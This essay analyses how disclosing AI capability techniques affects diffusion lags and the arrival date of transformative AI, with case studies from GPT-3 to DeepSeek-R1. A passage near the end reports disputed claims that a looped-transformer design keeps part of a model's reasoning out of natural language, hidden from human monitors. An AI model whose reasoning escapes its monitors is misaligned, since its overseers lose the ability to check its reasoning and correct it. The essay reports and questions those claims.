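# Does publishing AI capability techniques bring transformative AI closer? How to estimate the effect of disclosure and of the diffusion lag

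## What is disclosed, what the lag measures, and which date is at stake

Capability techniques are methods that make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run, such as a new network architecture, a better training recipe, or a way of getting more out of a finished model. The companies and universities that develop AI used to publish most of the techniques they found. In 2017, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* described most leading developers as highly, though not maximally, open. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) noted in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI had published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4. The diffusion lag is the time between a technique's private discovery and its working use by others, and a developer can lengthen or shorten it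 by choosing what to disclose. That choice may also affect when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Suppose a laboratory has a method that triples its effective compute, so that one training run now gives a result that used to need three times the computation. The laboratory can publish the method today or in a year. Would publishing today make transformative AI arrive earlier, and if so, by how much?

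A threefold saving from a single method is realistic. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been training models too large for the amount of text used to train them. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities the same year, estimates that applying these laws gives a roughly threefold saving for a model equal to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

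### Grades of disclosure

Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access. At the most closed level, only a small group in the company knows that the system exists. The levels of disclosure for a technique are slightly different from these levels of access to a system.

The least a laboratory can disclose is that a result is possible. Outsiders then know that it can be achieved but not how, and for a rich competitor that knowledge can be most of what was missing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, concluded that before GPT-3, DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the insight that such models were useful and that the gains from scaling them up were predictable. It ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first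 among the accelerating factors in its study. But OpenAI published a paper along with the demonstration, so nobody can tell how far rivals would have got on the news alone.

An outsider who learns the idea itself knows what to try but has to find the settings by experiment, which can take a little work or a lot. The Chinchilla result fits into a sentence (for a given amount of computation, train a smaller model on more text), and a competent team could act on it. A one-sentence description is not enough to reproduce a method that works only when a dozen settings are exactly right.

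A full recipe supplies the settings. Solaiman lists what eases replication: a technical paper on the training process, the training code, configuration details such as batch size, and logs such as the training loss. A recipe mainly saves trial and error, which can cost more than the final training run. Rethink Priorities put the compute for GPT-3's final run at about $12 million and the total, with preliminary and failed runs, at about $49 million. Meta's researchers had the GPT-3 paper when they set out to replicate the model, but they still spent an estimated $6 million in total, including $1.7 million on the final run. The estimates are very uncertain (the range for GPT-3's total is $15 million to $130 million), but they don't suggest that a published paper removes the need to experiment.

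Published code saves outsiders from having to implement a technique themselves. In the case studies, open-source tools for large-scale training rank third among the accelerating factors, after publicity and sponsored computing power. However, the two main obstacles to building a model like GPT-3 were getting hardware and experienced staff, which code does not provide.

Weights are a model's trained parameters. Anyone who has them and the hardware to run them can use the model without permission, retrain it and remove its safety controls, and the developer cannot take them back. After developers released the weights of several GPT-3-like models in 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run one on their own setup, while only well-funded companies and their partners had managed to train one. Weights do not show how the developer produced them. *Open-Sourcing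 Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open releases from releases in which anyone can download some components, usually the weights and architecture, while the developer withholds the rest. Outsiders can learn a new architecture from such a partial release, but not a more efficient training schedule. If a method triples effective compute in training, a two-page memo could reveal more about it than the finished model does.

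A product reaches the most people but is among the least revealing about method. Users of a hosted chatbot send inputs and read outputs. An API, the interface through which other software queries a model, sometimes also lets customers train the model further on their own data. Some technical facts still leak. Solaiman notes that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API, using a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI. Such leaks probably matter less than the product's demonstration to competitors and investors that the result is possible. The product's revenue also pays for more research.

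A laboratory does not fully control how much it discloses. Stability AI planned to release its image model Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. Staff who change employers also take ideas with them, and Pilz and colleagues regard this as the main way ideas spread once developers stop publishing.

### Stages of the lag

Two other stages can come between private discovery and working use elsewhere. People inside rival laboratories learn of the technique, and the public learns of it. These stages can be months apart, and their order can vary, since a rival can have a working version before the public has heard of the technique. Rethink Priorities' dates for GPT-3 show how far apart the stages can be. The starting date and the last column are calculated from its estimates.

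| Event | Date | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready | about January 2020 | 0 |
| OpenAI publishes the paper | May 2020 | 4 |
| DeepMind has a better model, Gopher | December 2020 | 11 |
| Meta releases OPT-175B, a deliberate replication | May 2022 | 27 |

The lag for GPT-3 is therefore four months if measured to public knowledge, 11 months if measured to use by a top rival, and 27 months if measured to an open replication. All three figures are too short if the lag should be measured from discovery, because the technique worked before anyone could have written it up. The table has no row for the stage when rivals know and the public does not, because conversations and job changes rarely leave a dated record.

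Gopher also shows that publication dates can overstate the diffusion lag. DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine months, so measuring the lag from paper to paper would have placed DeepMind at least nine months further behind than it was. For the arrival of transformative AI, the stage of diffusion that matters is working use inside laboratories that could build it first or whose discoveries reach the leader. Public knowledge matters to the extent that it brings such use forward.

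### Transformative AI, the frontier and effective compute

The term transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

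- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), his colleague Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it and tended to picture something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to.

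Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI dates it to the transition itself, while most of his detailed definition requires only that systems capable of causing the transition exist. Those systems must be adopted before the transition happens, and a disclosure could speed adoption without bringing the first capable system any closer. A model of technical progress most naturally gives the capability date, when the frontier crosses some level. The frontier here means the most capable systems in existence, released or not. For example, Gopher was part of the frontier from December 2020 until DeepMind published, though the public did not know about it.

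Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better techniques. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), it doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute grew 300,000-fold, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 25.

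Suppose, using invented numbers, that laboratory A has 10 units of compute and the method that triples effective compute, so it has 30 effective units. Laboratory B has 20 units without the method, so it has 20 effective units, and A is at the frontier. If A publishes and B adopts the method, B has 60 effective units and the frontier doubles from 30 to 60. If B had only 5 units to start with, publication would raise it to 15 effective units, and the frontier would stay at A's 30.

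*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a median doubling time of 8.4 months for the part of effective compute that comes from better algorithms, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that pace, a tripling equals about 13 months of algorithmic progress, or 7 to 23 months across the interval. Raw compute has also grown by about 4.1 times a year among notable models, so a tripling equals only five or six months of progress from both factors combined. These figures measure the size of the technique's gain, but they don't show how far publishing it moves the date, and that effect can be zero.

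The factor of three may not hold for every laboratory either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend strongly on the scale of training. By its account, the move from recurrent networks to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing, both scale-dependent changes, could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. That finding rests partly on extrapolation, but if it is right, a method that A measures as a threefold gain may be worth much less to a small laboratory and more to one bigger than A.

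### When publication can move the date

Secrecy generally does not slow the laboratory that holds the technique. Laboratory A has its 30 effective units from the day the method works, whether or not anyone else hears of it. If A would reach transformative AI first, using its own discoveries and an unchanged budget, then publishing today instead of in a year does not change when transformative AI arrives. Secrecy can still slow a laboratory slightly. Researchers like to publish, as Bostrom points out, so a secretive laboratory may hire less well, and one that hides results from its own staff gets less use out of them.

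Publishing a technique moves the date only if others would reach the goal first, if they build something the leader then uses, or if publication changes how much money and effort go into AI. Publishing a year earlier or later should not shift the date by much more than a year, because after a year of secrecy the world has the method plus a year of other progress. The shift could be larger if some opportunity has closed in the meantime.

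B, with its 20 units, is an example of overtaking. Overtaking requires a rival that has more compute or some other advantage, lacks this method, and would not soon have found it on its own.

The leading developer can reach transformative AI sooner by using what others share, even if nobody overtakes it. Rethink Priorities counts this speed-up among the most important effects of diffusion. A toy model in Bostrom's notes, which he offers for a different purpose and calls too simple to be realistic, illustrates the effect. In the model, advanced AI needs k key ideas, and each arrives independently at a rate r per researcher-year. Then n researchers working together for y years have any given idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), and all of them with probability q^k. If k is five and two equal laboratories each have a 60% chance of finding any one idea within five years, each has about an 8%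 chance of finding all five alone, and the chance that at least one does is about 15%. If they pool everything, the chance is about 42%. This comparison is between total secrecy and total sharing, so publishing a single technique, which is one idea among many, has a correspondingly smaller effect. It also assumes that both laboratories share. If B keeps its own improvements to itself, A gets them only through leaks and job changes.

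Publishing can increase or decrease the money and effort that go into AI research. A striking publication attracts investors and researchers, but companies that cannot keep an advantage have less reason to pay for the next one. Bostrom therefore distinguished a decision by one laboratory from a rule that binds all of them. He thought it plausible that a laboratory that opened up voluntarily would speed progress, but found the effect of a general rule ambiguous. Extra effort today can also use up easy improvements that others would have made later, so part of the gain is temporary.

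### Date, gap and desirability

Arguments about publication often fail to distinguish whether the date moves, whether the gap between leader and followers changes, and whether the change is good. In the example where B has 5 units, publication cuts A's lead in effective compute from 6:1 to 2:1 without moving the date. The date can also move while the ratio stays the same, when ideas flow back to the leader and raise everyone's effective compute by the same factor.

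Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in both ways. The arrival date depends mainly on the performance effect at the best-funded laboratories. The access effect determines how many others can follow and how soon.

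Whether an earlier date would be good depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom observes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who prioritize those now alive have a reason to want powerful AI sooner, if it would lengthen lives. People who give future generations equal weight will focus on the risk of permanent catastrophe. Bostrom is uncertain whether an earlier date would raise or lower that risk, because it would leave less time to prepare for AI but also less time exposed to other dangers. He expected a marginal increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. Most research was already public in 2017, so one more paper added little, but a laboratory that has kept its research private for years may have more to reveal.

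Bostrom put more weight on the gap. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else works. A developer with an eight-month lead can do the safety work and still be first. If a publication cuts the lead to four months without changing the arrival date, the developer can no longer do both.

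## Measuring how long a technique stays private

Outsiders usually can't see when a laboratory first gets a technique to work, or when a rival does. They can see when papers, announcements and products appear. A lag taken from the public record is therefore an interval between two public dates, and it needs two corrections. If the discoverer kept the technique private for h₁ months before showing it, and the rival kept its own working version private for h₂ months, then

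diffusion lag = interval between public dates + h₁ − h₂

Rethink Priorities' estimates cover every term for GPT-3 and Gopher. The papers appeared 19 months apart, h₁ was about four months and h₂ about twelve, which gives the 11-month lag reported earlier. The raw interval overstates that lag by almost three quarters. It can also understate the lag. If a laboratory keeps a discovery private for a year, and a rival copies it and releases the copy three months after the announcement, the measured lag is three months but the true lag is fifteen.

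### Cases with dates

| Discovery, first shown | Follower | Months between | What the follower had to work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020, unpublished at the time | 7 | The GPT-3 paper |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022, weights on request | 23 | The paper and two more years of public research and tools |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold (academics), July 2021 | about 7 | An outline of the architecture |
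| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025, weights open to all | 4 | A demonstration and a general description |
| o1, September 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), February 2025 | 5 | The same, and R1's paper for the last five weeks |

The 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B mostly reflect money, staff and willingness to release. Rethink Priorities found that neither data nor algorithmic insight was a significant bottleneck, because most of the insights became public. Hardware also improved during that time, and the chips Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Other groups developed nine comparable models before OPT-175B but did not make the weights widely available, so dating the technique's spread by the first open replica leaves out all nine.

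The measured lag also depends on what counts as open. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers it approved. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Rethink Priorities was still 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner test of what outsiders can do without published methods. DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins won a blind prediction contest in November 2020, but the company did not publish its methods until 15 July 2021. By then a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, and its paper came out the same day. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says the team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its specific architecture, loss functions or training innovations. The team knew that a single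 trained network turned sets of related protein sequences into a structure, using attention (the core mechanism of transformers) and a module that accounts for rotations in space.

RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of structural similarity for the contest's proteins, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute. Epoch read the scores off a chart and estimated the compute. The lag to a rough copy was therefore about seven months. The lag to a full equivalent built independently is unknown, because DeepMind published its method before anyone had built one.

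Epoch thinks such cases may show a "four minute mile" effect, in which groups put serious effort into something once another group has shown it is possible. If so, the time between a demonstration and a copy is shorter than the time rivals would have needed if they hadn't heard about it.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it disclosed the general approach, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. OpenAI also disclosed that results improved with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each question.

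OpenAI withheld the training algorithm, the problems it had used, the model's size and the amount of compute. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival could not simply collect the full reasoning text and train on it. On the scale of disclosure grades, OpenAI had shown that the result was possible and revealed part of the idea.

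DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, let users try a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after the announcement. In January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing most of the training method. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3, a base model it had already trained, and gave it problems, mainly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct answers and updated the model with an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and scores each one against the group's average. The paper also described approaches that had failed, which saves others from repeating them. DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code.

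DeepSeek developed GRPO, a main ingredient of R1, and published it in early 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. R1 was therefore not purely a copy of o1.

Other laboratories followed at about the same speed. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. Epoch AI dates xAI's Grok-3 mini to 19 February 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 24 February. Both models appeared about a month after DeepSeek's paper, probably too soon for it to have been their main source. It seems more likely that both companies had been working on reasoning models since OpenAI's announcement or earlier.

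Anthropic may have had the method working long before it released a product that used it. The essay's author at Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented the method within about two weeks of the announcement, and found this plausible. This is hearsay, but if it is right, about five of the months between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went into turning a working method into a product, and measuring the lag by release dates, as is usual, overstates it here by a factor of ten. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make h₁ in the formula greater than zero, but nobody outside the company has estimated its value.

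Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. That guess assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute, so it is in effect an estimate for GPT-4o. Epoch puts R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four fifths of R1's total. The tenfold difference is therefore mostly a difference between the two base models, and it gives little indication of how much compute DeepSeek needed to add reasoning once it knew this was possible. Epoch also considers many of the claims about R1's cheapness overstated.

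The split helps explain the speed. DeepSeek already had a base model, or was about to finish one, and applied the new method to it. A technique applied at the end of training can spread in weeks because rivals can use it on models they already have, but they can't adopt a new architecture until their next full training run.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Case studies are few and slow to compile. Epoch AI also publishes a running estimate of how far the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lag behind the best closed ones. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

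For each day in a period, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The gap for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch averages the gaps over the period. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results. It counts the older leader as not significantly better if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

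The gap averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The 2026 gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The 5% rule is lenient. If Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the older leader's, the 2026 gap would be six months. For example, Epoch scores Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). If Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to beat 151.6, the gap was five months on the day Kimi was released. It then grew by a day each day, and would have exceeded six months by the end of Epoch's period if no better open model had appeared.

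The choice of test therefore changes the 2026 figure by two months, twice the change since the earlier period. The second period also lasted only five months and ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. So the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open developers are falling behind.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than any public index can show.

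### Why a gap between models is not a lag in techniques

A technique can stay private for much less or much more than the four months.

Training time alone can put months between two models. In Epoch AI's example, a follower learns every innovation in a closed model on the day of its release and then needs three months for a new training run. The two models would be at least three months apart even with no lag in knowledge.

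Developers also differ in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At the growth rates given earlier for language models (raw compute up 4.1-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency doubling every 8.4 months), effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. By this rough estimate, a follower that learned every technique immediately but had a tenth of the compute would still be nearly a year behind.

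That is much longer than the four to six months Epoch measures. Effective compute grows by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 over four to six months, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must be making up the remaining factor of 3 to 4.5 in some other way, or only appear to be doing so on the benchmarks. In a more extreme case, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores two points lower, with about an eleventh of the training compute (the figure for GPT-5 is speculative). Ordinary algorithmic progress over that time would account for a factor of about 1.6.

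Training on the leader's outputs could supply much of the rest. A follower puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which people loosely call distillation. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (word fragments), to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%.

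Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models by training on their outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. Epoch thinks the patchy evidence on distillation weakly suggests a several-fold saving in compute across a broad range of abilities. That is about the size of the remaining factor above, but the match may be a coincidence, since benchmark optimisation would produce the same pattern.

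Distillation lets a follower copy what a model can do without learning how its developer achieved it, so the gap between models can close while the technique stays private. Epoch doubts that distillation alone can produce good reasoning across many kinds of task, because that usually requires the follower to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that relies on a rival's outputs also stays behind the rival. It is unlikely to reach transformative AI first this way, although it may get close enough for its own discoveries to matter.

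So a four-month gap between models can occur with almost no technique lag, if followers already know the techniques and are waiting for their training runs to finish, or with a lag of a year or more, if they are compensating for what they don't know by training on the leading models' outputs.

Lags among the best-funded laboratories matter more for the arrival date of transformative AI, because those laboratories have enough compute to use a new method at the frontier. There is little evidence on these lags. DeepMind was about 11 months behind GPT-3. After OpenAI announced o1, well-funded rivals took between a few weeks and five months to follow, and the full lag also includes however long OpenAI had held the method back. A range from a few months to a year seems reasonable for a large, conspicuous advance, but it may be a poor guide to the many smaller improvements that companies never announce,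 which could stay private for much longer or leak unnoticed.

### How techniques get out

Job announcements show when researchers move, but not what knowledge they take with them. Researchers go from the richest laboratories to smaller ones, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. They also move the other way, especially from universities into industry. The leading laboratories pay more: junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI suspects that this is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If so, the leaders may gain as much knowledge through hiring as they lose.

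Rumours leave almost no trace. Researchers at different companies talk to each other and may pass on only the fact that some approach worked. The story of Anthropic's two-week reimplementation, for example, reached Epoch this way.

Papers and software carry far more detail. Rethink Priorities describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, specialised tools and published details of methods each make the next model easier to build, even though nobody has released full instructions for building that model. A laboratory that keeps its best technique secret can therefore still shorten the lag by publishing related tools. The largest companies also read this literature and can easily study open-weight models, so anything DeepSeek publishes is available to OpenAI.

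Outsiders can also reconstruct a method from hints, as the RoseTTAFold team did. The hints can come from a talk, a system's behaviour, or what its developer boasts about. But outsiders have to test each guess with an experiment, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if they could learn everything they needed from leaks.

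A laboratory that stops publishing closes only some of these channels, because its employees still change jobs and talk, and rivals still see the product. Delaying publication therefore lengthens the lag by less than the delay itself, and perhaps by very little for an advance as visible as o1.

### Declining publication

In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated a 70% probability that the three leading language model developers would become more closed on average. In February 2024 Semafor reported that top AI firms had begun asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. For a decade these companies had attracted academics partly by promising to let them publish. They reconsidered after the release of ChatGPT, because research results had become products.

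Press reports in 2025 described a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on generative-AI papers that the company considers strategic. The length of an embargo measures one part of the lag, the wait before a technique becomes public. But an embargo can also make a technique appear to spread faster than it does. If DeepMind holds a paper for six months while a rival learns the method through a new employee, the interval between the two companies' public dates shrinks by six months, although the true lag has not changed.

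*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports on a study that found that the AI industry was withholding key information.

Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis counted the research papers of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. Their July 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its results appear in Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. Of the 317 companies, 166 had never led a research paper. Together, the 317 companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, about 0.1%. Sixteen companies accounted for about 60% of the group's papers and 92% of its citations, and OpenAI alone for 39% of the citations. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers.

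These numbers are weaker evidence about the lag than they look. They don't track publication over time, so they can't show that companies publish less than they used to. The group includes only startups, which leaves out Google and Meta, two of the largest sources of published AI research. Many of the 317 probably build products on other companies' models and have no capability techniques to disclose. The count also misses work that staff published without naming their employer. And a company can publish a paper without revealing its methods, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 report. The finding about OpenAI's authors is the most relevant, because OpenAI certainly has techniques that rivals would like to know.

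Secrecy also biases any average of past lags, because the table above includes only techniques that got out. The lags of techniques that are still private have not ended, and nobody can add them to the sample. As companies disclose less, the sample omits a growing share of techniques, and its average becomes a worse guide to the lags of those it omits.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Private laboratories also adopt techniques from the public literature. A possible recent case is recurrent depth, also known as the looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes each piece of text through its layers once, while a recurrent one passes it through some of them repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it produces the next word without more parameters.

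In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used the method in GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) repeated the report and wrote that the method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, but that it also prevents human monitors from reading the part of the model's reasoning that is no longer in natural language.

OpenAI has not published the architecture, and the reporting may be wrong. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the design as rumour, and in a separate note suggested that the journalist might have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disputed the alarm. In a statement included in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra,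 is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how much looping there can be but does not rule it out, since a model could reuse a modest number of layers and stay within that limit.

Raschka's history of the idea, which Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* gives in Chinese translation, begins with the Universal Transformer of 2018 and continues through work by ByteDance and Google to Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from 2026. If The Information is right, about eight years passed between the publication of the idea and its use in a leading model. Every laboratory could read the papers from the start, so none of that time was a diffusion lag in the sense used here. The time went into finding out whether the method was worth using at scale, and how to do so.

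If OpenAI did find that out, only the choices that make the technique work in a very large model are still private. The news report has already given rivals a reason to look for them.

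## Estimating when others would have found the technique anyway

Publishing a technique saves other laboratories only the time they would have needed without the publication. If a rival would have found the same method eight months from now, publishing today can give it to the rival at most eight months early, however large the method's gain. For one rival:

time saved = months to working use without the disclosure − months to working use with it

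Both counts start on the date of disclosure. Others need time to implement even a fully described technique, so disclosure usually saves them less time than rediscovery would have taken. Without disclosure, they could also learn the technique from a leak or a new hire, so that count ends at the leak, the hire or rediscovery, whichever comes first.

A laboratory usually chooses between publishing now and publishing later, so secrecy can delay a rival by no more than the time until later publication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory sees a 50% chance that its main rival already has the method, a 30% chance that the rival will find it within a year (after six months on average), and a 20% chance that the rival will need three years. The mean time to rediscovery is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 36 = 9 months. But if the laboratory would otherwise publish in a year, secrecy delays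 the rival by at most an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.2 months. More than half of that comes from the 20% chance of a three-year wait, which is also the hardest of the three probabilities to judge.

When one laboratory rediscovers a technique, the others don't benefit unless that laboratory publishes it. Suppose three rivals search independently and each needs 24 months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The first will succeed after 8 months on average and the last after 44. If the first publishes, all three will have the method after about 8 months, whereas each would wait 24 months on average if none of them published. Publishing a technique therefore saves more time when other laboratories are secretive.

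### When the compute trend would have reached GPT-3

Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities case studies, estimated in 2022 how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 was. GPT-3 was largely a scaled-up GPT-2, so he mainly asked when somebody would have been expected to train a language model with as much computation as GPT-3 used, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. He combined three estimates.

One method extends the average trend. Cottier used a straight edge on a chart of earlier models' training compute to estimate when various trend lines would reach GPT-3's level. The lines gave very different dates, so he weighted them by how relevant he thought each one was.

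| Trend line | Months after GPT-3's actual publication | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 17 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Language models, recent large-scale era | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| All AI models, whole deep learning era | 33 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Unusually large models only | 22 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| All AI models, recent large-scale era | 75 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| Weighted average | | | 24.9 |

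Another estimate uses the upper range of the trend, because the leading developers spend more than average. Language models with ten times the trend's compute were common. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about eleven times the trend and more than a third of GPT-3's compute. The trend for language models reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute in late July 2020, so by this estimate a model like GPT-3 would have been expected only two months after OpenAI published it.

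The remaining estimate, 12 months, is based on one person's opinion. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

He gave the average trend a weight of 30%, the upper range 50% and the researcher's opinion 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.5 + 1 + 2.4 ≈ 11 months

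That puts the expected arrival in April 2021. Cottier's 90% interval is 5 to 17 months.

Cottier acknowledges the weaknesses of this evidence. The average trend describes a typical milestone system, not the most expensive one, so it probably gives too late a date. The upper range is based on a rough look at a chart, though he thinks it is closer to what he wanted to know. The researcher's remark was off-hand and not a direct claim about when people expected GPT-3. The average trend accounts for 7.5 of the 11 months, although Cottier trusts it less than the upper range. Using the upper range alone would suggest that GPT-3 was hardly early.

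Cottier also warns that the interval is too narrow, because the two trend estimates use the same data and their errors are correlated. He gave each of the three estimates a margin of 10 months either side. If their errors were independent, combining them with his weights would give a margin of about 6 months, which matches his interval. If the two trend estimates err together, the combined margin is about 8 months, and the interval becomes 3 to 19 months. The 10-month margin is also too small, because it is one standard deviation of the trend results, excluding the 75-month outlier, and a 90% interval for a normal distribution needs about 16 months. With both corrections, the interval runs from about −3 to 24 months, so the method can't rule out that GPT-3 arrived on schedule.

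The method is also hard to apply to other techniques. Cottier thinks GPT-3 was early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for the compute before others were, and the trend in past spending gives some idea of when others would have been willing. There is no comparable trend for estimating when others would have found a new architecture or training algorithm.

### How much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind

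An early arrival doesn't by itself show that it sped up anyone else's work. Cottier separately guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

He started from the 11 months and lowered the figure for two reasons. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but didn't surprise specialists. He also thought his trend estimates hadn't fully captured the growing interest in such models at the top laboratories since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans.

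The main evidence from inside DeepMind comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper. He told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. But he also said the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models for AI alignment research soon after he joined the company in October 2019, months before OpenAI published GPT-3. So GPT-3 probably accelerated an existing project, which fits a speedup of some months better than one of several years.

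Turc was less definite about Google. She thought somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google had the resources to do so earlier, but didn't know whether Google would have made it a priority. The researcher's remark about a year also supports a speed-up, though Cottier had already included it in his starting figure of 11 months.

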